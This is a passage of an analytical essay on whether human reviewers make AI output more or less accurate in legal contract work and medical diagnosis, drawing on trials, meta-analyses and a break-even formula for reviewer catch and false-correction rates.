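Crosby has also tried to build a better test, a negotiation benchmark it launched in June 2026 with micro1, an AI training startup (Artificial Lawyer, *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group*, 2026). The benchmark treats a negotiation as a series of judgement calls, including what to leave alone and how hard to push. micro1 compares redlining to poker and says that "there is rarely a single right move". The benchmark may help Crosby choose and train models, but it won't measure how many mistakes Crosby's lawyers miss.

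Disagreement among experts also doesn't justify failing to count plain errors. Two senior lawyers may differ over whether to accept Delaware law, but both would call it a mistake to invent a clause or overlook an unlimited liability. Crosby could have a second lawyer reread a random sample of the contracts it has returned and publish the number of such errors found.

The performance figures that Crosby and its investors have made public mostly measure speed and volume. Upstarts Media reported a median turnaround of 58 minutes and 1,000 contracts every three weeks. Lux Capital's *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billiable Hour for Laywers*, another investor's account, also promises less than an hour, while Daniels told Stanford Law School that it takes two to four hours, perhaps because the figures measure different things. Daniels also said that only one company had not continued after a trial.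 Crosby's work may well be good, but clients who can't judge legal quality would probably stay for the speed and the fixed price even if it were mediocre.

The lack of error rates will matter more as review gets shorter. According to Upstarts Media, Crosby often cut a review to 30 minutes, and Daniels hoped to bring it down to between three and five. Bain Capital Ventures describes the long-term goal as getting a lawyer's minutes per page "as close to zero as possible". Just reading a 15-page agreement takes perhaps half an hour. With five minutes, a lawyer has 20 seconds per page. She can think about the passages the AI has flagged but must trust the AI on most of the others. If it overlooks the liability clause, she probably will too, and the client will be relying on the AI alone despite her signature.

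## The case for removing routine human approval

If a lawyer signs contracts she has barely read, her firm could drop the signature and lose little. Some people go further and argue that human approval can make the work worse, because reviewers will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The best-known version of this argument is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, in August 2026. Whyte and Wachter were answering this essay.

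Emanuel and his co-authors claim that language models already match or beat licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen, since AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose some of their skill. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, it will also be better than the two together, so a doctor who stays to correct the AI's errors will probably make care worse. Axios quotes their forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

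The claim does not extend to surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures, which still need people. The essay also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary for clinicians.

Two of the four authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, whose models feature in the essay's evidence, and in Curai Health, an online primary care company that his son Neal runs. The other two are Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. He may be right, but that is a reason to read those essays as sceptically as this one.

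### How a correction can do harm

AI that is better than a doctor may also be better than AI and a doctor together. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel explains that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors. The better the AI gets, the more likely it is that a given correction is a mistake.

In the earlier example, the AI got 100 of 1,000 redlines wrong. The lawyer properly fixed 60 of those and spoiled 9 good ones, so her review left clients much better off. If the AI gets only one in 1,000 wrong, she can fix one at most, but she will still spoil about ten if she keeps making 1% of the good ones worse.

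But a doctor who learns that the AI is almost always right might start to overrule it only when she knows something it doesn't, such as that the patient stopped taking his pills a month ago. Even if she is the weaker judge overall, she can still improve the results, provided she is right more often than not when she overrules it. The numbers also give every error the same weight, though catching one fatal dose could justify ten unnecessary blood tests.

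The argument depends on how doctors behave when they disagree with AI, and for evidence of this Emanuel and his co-authors rely on two reviews of experiments with people, AI and the two combined. The argument also depends on AI being the better judge, and most of their evidence is about that.

### Four comparisons with doctors

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the main figures from the essay.

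| AI system | Test | AI's result | Doctors' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Google) | 159 consultations with patient actors | Drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% | 50% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 377 difficult published cases | Ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Diagnostic Orchestrator (Microsoft) | 56 difficult published cases | Right about four times as often as the doctors, at 19.1% lower cost | About 20% right |
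| Voice-based insulin adviser | Randomised trial in type 2 diabetes | Median of 15 days to the best dose | More than 56 days |

These gaps are large and probably understate what AI can do now, because newer models have replaced all the language models in the table. However, the doctors were at a disadvantage in most of these tests.

AMIE is a language model that Google trained to interview patients. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of a study that compared it with 20 primary care physicians across 149 scenarios. Actors playing patients consulted both AMIE and one of the physicians by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures. Epocrates reports that in the later version that the essay cites, AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, against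 37% for the physicians.

Tu and colleagues urge caution because the physicians weren't used to treating people by text chat, whereas Google had trained AMIE partly on thousands of simulated chats. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a newer study of 100 scenarios in which physicians and one version of AMIE work by video. Video is much closer to how doctors normally see patients remotely, but the patients are still actors.

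The actors preferred AMIE on 24 of 26 measures, in a study that also assessed communication and empathy. This counts against the view that software can't reassure people, although the actors weren't really frightened. Prasad also doubts that reassurance is a reason to keep doctors. He suggests that an oncologist may spend 5% of the week on long talks about the end of life, and that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could often console the patient instead.

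The o3 comparison uses cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which an expert works through a difficult diagnosis in front of colleagues. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*. The model is given the whole written presentation and ranks up to ten diagnoses, and another model checks whether the list includes the right one. The checking model agreed with physicians' scoring 86% of the time, so the results are a little noisy, but not nearly enough to explain a 44-point gap. The cases lean towards rare diseases and unusual presentations, which suits a model trained on far more text than any internist has read.

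Microsoft's test is more like real diagnosis because the doctor or AI has to gather the details of the case. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), each doctor or AI started with a summary of two or three sentences, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate model with the full file revealed only what they asked for. In Microsoft's system, one model plays five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to poor-value tests.

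One patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, o3 fixed on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

Microsoft's system was right in about 80% of cases, at roughly $2,400 per case. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9% at $2,963, and the best reached 41%. The doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. But they were all generalists, who might normally send such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines or AI, because the answers were online. In October 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported a smaller lead for Microsoft's new tool, which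 was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

A bigger problem with using such a system without a doctor is that none of Microsoft's cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often it would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Most people who see a family doctor with a headache don't have a brain tumour, and an AI tested only on unusual cases might send too many of them for scans.

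The insulin trial is the only one of the four with real patients under treatment, and it shows a benefit that doesn't depend on the AI being smarter than a doctor. Finding the right dose of insulin takes a series of small adjustments. Software can check in with a patient every day, while a doctor may have to wait for the next appointment, which probably explains much of the difference. But the trial had only 16 patients in each arm, which a reader of Prasad's post complains about.

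According to epocrates, Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is partly defensible, although it may look like a double standard because their own evidence includes GPT-4. If an old model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, but an old model's loss is weak evidence about its successors.

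### Who gathers the facts

Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it is given curated facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. He doubts that AI can get those facts from patients, who often don't know which details matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it read a summary.

In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness. A volunteer who read that the patient had the worst headache of her life might tell the AI about a "bad headache", which the patient herself would be unlikely to do. This is a good criticism of the study, but real patients also leave things out because they are embarrassed or have forgotten.

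The best evidence for removing routine approval is a study of 461 real visits. An AI interviewed each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's advice then saw the patient. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The AI had collected the facts itself, so the result is hard to attribute to curated facts. But the physicians may not have read the AI's advice, and comparing recommendations doesn't show which patients would have recovered sooner.

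An unsigned comment on Prasad's post offers another explanation for why doctors seem to add nothing. In most of these studies, an expert checks the case and removes anything false or irrelevant before the model receives it, so there is nothing left for a doctor to correct. In a real clinic, records contain old mistakes that people have copied from note to note, and the doctor may be the only person trying to find out what is true.

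Buckley and colleagues' results give this some support. When o3 saw only the first event in a patient's history, its list included the right diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth event, that figure had risen by 28 percentage points. They also gave their own system, which runs on a newer model, the referral letters of 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. Its first choice matched the confirmed or suspected diagnosis in 35 of them. But in a group of 26 cases where the letter didn't mention the diagnosis, its first choice was right in only six. Six is still impressive for patients like these, but the lower success rate suggests that the system often did well because a person had already written down the right diagnosis.

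This is a strong reason to have someone examine the patient and check the record before the AI reaches a conclusion, but a much weaker reason to have a doctor approve the conclusion afterwards. Prasad imagines AI making the decisions while a local nurse with a good bedside manner visits the patient at home. The nurse could notice that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, and the AI could take that into account.

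### Small debts and visas

Law firms have less evidence than hospitals about whether AI outperforms their professionals, but two English firms let software do more of the work than most. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law in spring 2025 and LawFairy in February 2026.

Garfield handles debts of up to £10,000. A user uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor appears solvent. Legal Futures reports that it can then write a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, Garfield drafts an answer, and it can take the claim as far as preparing the trial documents. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber, who usually wrote off such debts because chasing them cost too much.

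Young says in Thomas's *Future of law* (2026) that Garfield combines a language model with a deterministic expert system, which applies fixed rules and gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. The rules follow England's court procedure and have overall control of the process. For example, a rule can work out whether a deadline has passed, while a language model is better suited to reading an angry email from a debtor who says the work was shoddy. Young says this arrangement greatly reduces hallucinations. The SRA adds that Garfield can't propose case law, which language models are particularly prone to inventing, and Legal Era reports that the firm gives no advice on the merits of a case.

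At Garfield, the user approves each step, and a lawyer checks any document that a language model helped write. The user is well placed to spot a wrong invoice number but may miss a mistake in a court form, so the two checks probably catch different errors.

Young told Thomas in April 2026 that Garfield's lawyers now seldom change anything and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right about small debts, where the rules are clear and a mistake usually costs little. But rare changes don't show that the lawyers do harm. If they alter one letter in 200 and are right each time, they are still useful, though perhaps not worth their cost. Garfield could find out by having another lawyer judge whether each change made the document better or worse.

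It has also been slow to act on the idea. A year after announcing his plan to move to sampling, Young described a process in which a lawyer still checked everything a language model had helped create. He evidently still considers removing that check riskier than keeping it.

LawFairy deals with visas, sponsorship and citizenship. Its head of commercial, Sebastian Jenks, told Thomas that many cases depend on objective criteria in the immigration rules, which suit a deterministic system. For instance, checking whether an applicant earns enough for a certain visa means comparing two numbers. Other questions require judgement, such as whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth or whether a refusal would interfere too much with someone's family life. For those, LawFairy's system organises the evidence and flags the case for a person. Users can also bring in a regulated adviser at any stage.

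The case for dropping routine approval may be strongest for salary calculations, because it doesn't require AI to have better judgement than a lawyer. A lawyer who approves each calculation only repeats the comparison, and she might make a mistake. Her time would be better spent checking that the firm has written the rule correctly, since a mistake there would affect every applicant.

The two kinds of question are not always easy to tell apart, however. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warns that such a system may not recognise when the facts trigger an exception or a discretion that its rules leave out. Suppose a father earns too little for a visa but has a seriously ill child in Britain. He clearly fails the salary rule, and may give up without learning that he could have argued his case on family grounds. A lawyer reading the file might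 have noticed the child. LawFairy therefore has to spot cases that only look simple, and Jenks gives no figures on how often it misses one.

### Better notes, same outcomes

Eric Topol, a cardiologist, objects that the JAMA essay's claim "remains unproven" because the studies don't come from real-world medicine. Emanuel largely concedes the point about the evidence, telling Southwick that few studies have taken place in real clinical situations. He attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. He adds that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, which makes it hard to say what error rate AI has to beat.

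Sumant Ranji makes a more general objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. People who try to improve hospitals distinguish processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient gets better. Ranji says decades of this work have shown that doing better on a measured process doesn't necessarily mean better care. Most of the comparisons in the essay measure processes. His main example is a large trial in Kenya.

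*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. Patients there are treated by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to receive an AI tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

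The tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o. It read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. Officers could ignore the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Family doctors decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which patients had been treated with the AI available.

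The officers' records improved with AI. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients seen with the AI tool and 2.0% of those seen without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear effect on patients. The tool also made no clear difference to whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure, and patients were equally satisfied with or without it.

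An earlier study of AI Consult, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), looked more encouraging. It examined the tool in live care at Penda, and Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the tool cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 visits. The later trial is good support for Ranji's warning, since anyone who had seen only the earlier figures might have expected many more patients to recover.

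However, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the AI. About 98% of patients did fine without it, which left little room for improvement, and the trial was designed to detect a halving of failures. The researchers found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but they would have needed far more patients to rule out rare harms.

The trial also tested clinicians with AI's help, not AI alone, so it can't refute the claim that AI would do better by itself. One of its results fits the essay quite well. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal, its most serious warning, and rated the AI's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%, and the panel judged their choice to follow or ignore it unjustified in 72% of cases. If the advice was usually good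 and the officers often handled it badly, their freedom to overrule it may have wasted some of its value.

But 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and someone has to stop that advice from reaching patients. The AI also never saw a child's rash or heard a cough. It relied on the officers for its facts, so removing the officers would have removed its source of information along with their mistakes.

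To find out whether approval helps, researchers would need to compare two groups of clinicians. One group could overrule the AI. The other would examine the patient and then carry out the AI's plan, except in cases that met agreed criteria for a second look. Researchers would need to measure recoveries and harms as well as the quality of the notes. Such a trial would be hard to run because clinicians in the second group would have to give treatments they thought were wrong. Researchers could start with decisions where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as small changes to a dose.

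## Does a human reviewer make AI output more accurate?

A human reviewer's effect on the accuracy of AI output depends on how often the AI was right before review, and on how often the reviewer catches errors, correctly fixes the ones she catches, and changes correct output to something wrong.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are correct, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *r* her repair rate and *f* her false-correction rate. A share 1 − *f* of the correct outputs survives her review. She also rescues a share *cr* of the wrong ones, since she must both recognise an error and fix it properly. Accuracy after review is therefore

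*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*cr*

Review raises accuracy only if she fixes more outputs than she spoils, which means that

(1 − *a*)*cr* > *af*

Suppose a reviewer fixes half of the errors (*cr* = 0.5) and spoils 2% of the good outputs (*f* = 0.02). If the AI gets 800 of 1,000 contracts right, she fixes 100 of the bad ones and spoils 16 of the good ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 88.4%. If a better AI gets 980 right, she fixes 10 and spoils about 20, so accuracy falls from 98% to 97.0%.

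The reviewer breaks even when *a* = *cr*/(*cr* + *f*), which here is about 96.2%. Halving her false corrections to 1% would raise the break-even point to 98.0%. To raise it that much by catching more mistakes, she would have to fix every error the AI made. A firm with an accurate AI may therefore gain more from teaching reviewers to leave correct output alone than from training them to spot more errors.

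The formula treats the reviewer's rates as fixed, but as the AI improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot and she may overrule the AI less often. A firm that measured its reviewers on last year's AI can't assume the same figures hold for this year's.

It also counts every error equally. With the 98% system, she spoils about two contracts for each one she fixes, so her review still reduces losses if the average error she fixes is more than twice as costly as the average error she introduces. Suppose two of the AI's 20 bad contracts accept unlimited liability and will cost the client $500,000 each, while every other error costs $1,000. If she fixes those two and eight with minor errors, but introduces minor errors into 20 others, the client's losses fall from about $1 million to $30,000, even though more contracts contain errors.

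In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) say that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth including people who reduce the number of rare but very serious errors, even if AI alone is cheaper and more accurate on average. This works only if the reviewer catches those errors without introducing equally serious ones, as a doctor would by wrongly cancelling an urgent scan.

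### What 106 experiments found

Most experiments compare the scores of people alone, AI alone and the two together, so they report only the net effect, not a reviewer's rates. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

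| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
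| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its tool makes lawyers more accurate, even if the tool would be more accurate without them. The benefit to people may be somewhat smaller than +0.64, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped.

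One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with AI, while the AI alone again scored 73%.

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but people made its results worse in one and much better in the other. They must have fixed at least 63% of its errors in the bird task to gain 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results well.

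The split between deciding and creating is harder to apply. People chose from fixed options, such as "fake" or "genuine", in decision tasks and produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Contract review involves both, because the lawyer decides whether to accept a clause and, if she refuses, writes another one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. But only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant.

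These figures poorly predict what happens when a professional reviews the output of a 2026 model. The experiments ended when GPT-4 was a few months old, and about 85% of the results concern choices between fixed options. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people paid to do small online tasks. Newer AI is more accurate, which leaves a reviewer less to fix. It can also answer the reviewer's questions and point to evidence, which could make the review better or just make the reviewer more confident. The link between relative skill and the effect of review is more likely to hold than the average of −0.23.

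Reviews limited to medicine reach a similar result. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but the pair beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports more favourable results, with most of the 140 studies it surveys finding benefits for the combination. However, those studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

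There is little pooled evidence on language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 but could combine only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right, with a plausible range from 0.08 to almost 33 times. That range is too wide to be useful, and the individual trials are more informative.

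### Doctors with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

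This trial made many people doubt that doctors add anything to AI, but it is now out of date, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times. Even at the time, the doctors may have been getting worse advice than the 92% score suggests, because they wrote their own prompts while the researchers had refined theirs over several attempts. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case.

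Choosing a treatment is often less clear-cut than making a diagnosis. A shadow on the lung might call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or for repeat scans if the patient has only a short time to live. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 physicians made such decisions. Physicians using GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (43.7%) and higher than physicians without it (35.7%). They also took about two minutes longer per case than physicians without it.

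The scoring may have inflated the results of doctors who wrote more, because graders gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones. A doctor could add a harmful idea to a good answer without losing points. After the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of having GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. They also rated how much harm each answer might do, and judged the potential harm severe in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. On this evidence, AI raised the doctors' average score but didn't make dangerous answers any rarer, though a trial with five cases can't measure rare harms well.

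In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They used the same six cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, the clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered alone, then saw the AI's opinion and a table comparing the two opinions, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

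Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, close to the median of 89.5%). The gap between the AI alone and clinicians with AI was small enough that it could be due to chance. The 75% is what the group that saw the AI second scored before seeing it, so part of that group's seven-point gain might come from looking at the case again.

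More recent trials have used other models and specialties. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and showed about half of them suggestions from GPT-5. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model cleared for medical use in Europe. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians answer exam-style questions, then answer again after seeing the answer and sources from an AI called CORA.

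The trials measured different things, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
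| Bentegeac and colleagues, right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| MedPage Today, Prof. Valmed's first diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of these trials. This fairly strongly supports the JAMA essay's claim that a doctor's involvement can make good AI worse, at least on written cases. But Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* that students with a language model did better than the model alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors with AI had slightly higher odds of success than the AI alone, but the estimate was far too uncertain to show which did better.

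Written cases also favour AI. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. If AI is less accurate in a real clinic than on written cases, a doctor has more errors to fix.

In the Prof. Valmed trial, the AI made no difference to accuracy but more than halved the time per case, from 206 seconds to 94. The doctors were right 33% of the time, but their average confidence was 57%. The researchers saw signs that doctors relied on the AI too much and seldom too little, and a doctor who accepts every AI suggestion will be exactly as accurate as the AI. Roemer's students, by contrast, spent 505 seconds on a case with AI and 287 without it. The extra time may explain why they did better than the model, although the two trials used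 different people and cases.

### Working out a reviewer's rates

The dermatology trial is unusually useful because its published counts are detailed enough to work out how the doctors would have done as reviewers. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, as shown in the table. The doctors' final answers break down as follows.

| CORA's answer | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
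|---|---|---|
| Right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so *cr* was about 34%. They gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so *f* was about 10%. Those rates put the break-even point at about 76%, so the doctors would have improved an AI that was right 70% of the time, but they lowered CORA's accuracy by about five percentage points.

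CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which isn't among the strongest models. With GPT-5, it scored 93.0% on a larger set of similar questions. If the doctors' rates had stayed the same, they would have lowered that version's score by about seven points.

The same trial looks like a success from the doctors' side. AI helped them correct 110 wrong answers and led them to abandon only 23 right ones, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. Patients should therefore prefer a doctor who uses CORA to one who doesn't. But if CORA could answer alone, the trial would count against keeping the doctor, because she would lower the score.

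These rates can't be applied directly to full review, because the doctors committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. In 61 of the 67 cases counted as false corrections, they had kept their own wrong answer. A lawyer who starts from an AI draft has no earlier answer to defend, so she may spoil less good work, but she may also notice fewer mistakes. All the trials in the table used AI to advise doctors, so they are better evidence about AI-assisted service than about approving finished AI work.

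### Why reviewers reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is one likely source of false corrections. According to epocrates, it appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise. That would be a problem for full review, which depends on experts. But algorithm aversion could still affect only a few decisions in each study, so the 75% figure is little help in estimating how much good work reviewers spoil.

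In the kidney trial, GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis in 178 cases where the doctor had started with a wrong one. The doctors corrected themselves in 85 of those cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Only one doctor's answer went from right to wrong after a bad suggestion. At least on these cases, the doctors could have gained far more by trusting the AI more, with little risk.

Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake and say the doctor's ability to recognise a good suggestion may be a bigger bottleneck than the model's accuracy. They found no sign that the benefit depended on a doctor's experience or confidence in AI. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts are the most resistant, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

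A doctor who keeps her own diagnosis when an algorithm disagrees may be averse to algorithms, or she may have two plausible answers and no way to tell which is right. In the second case, she might ignore a colleague just as often. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare advice from a machine with advice from a person. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. So the source of advice seems to matter, although greater trust in people could be justified if their advice is better.

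Many firms would miss false corrections even if they tested their reviewers. If a firm plants errors in drafts and counts how many its lawyers find, it measures only their catch rate. It also needs to give them drafts it knows are correct and count how many they make worse.

The firm could then ask reviewers to name the fact the AI missed or misread before they overrule it. This would probably prevent some needless changes, but it would also prevent some good ones, because an experienced nurse or lawyer can be right that something is wrong before she can explain what it is. Where a mistake could be disastrous, the firm might let reviewers pause the work and call a colleague without giving a reason.

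### How the workflow changes the result

The trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues used the same cases, and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. Doctors gained only two points from an ordinary chatbot in Goh's earlier trial, but seven to ten points from a collaborative version in Everett's later one. Everett and colleagues credit the workflow for the larger gain. They are probably partly right, but the participants in their trial also had more experience with AI, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to one version or the other.

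In the later trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher than those who saw it second, but this difference could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about ten points. Those who saw it first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. When the AI gave the second opinion, these scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so its advice sometimes made clinicians' answers worse there too.

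The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them, and 3% of the time when it went first. A doctor who asks such a system for a second opinion may get her own opinion back and become more confident in it. A simple fix is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives hers.

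According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinicians in Liu and colleagues' 52 studies did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. At most AI-native firms, full review is a hand-off of this kind.

The dermatology trial gives reason for caution about showing reviewers the AI's sources. When CORA was right and the doctor was initially wrong, doctors adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor was initially right, doctors kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't.

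Those numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which sources supported the answers, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources look better. Still, the same thing could happen in a law firm. An AI might rewrite the liability clause and cite a real paragraph of the playbook that deals with something else. A lawyer who sees a plausible reference may check less than she would with none, which is a form of automation bias.

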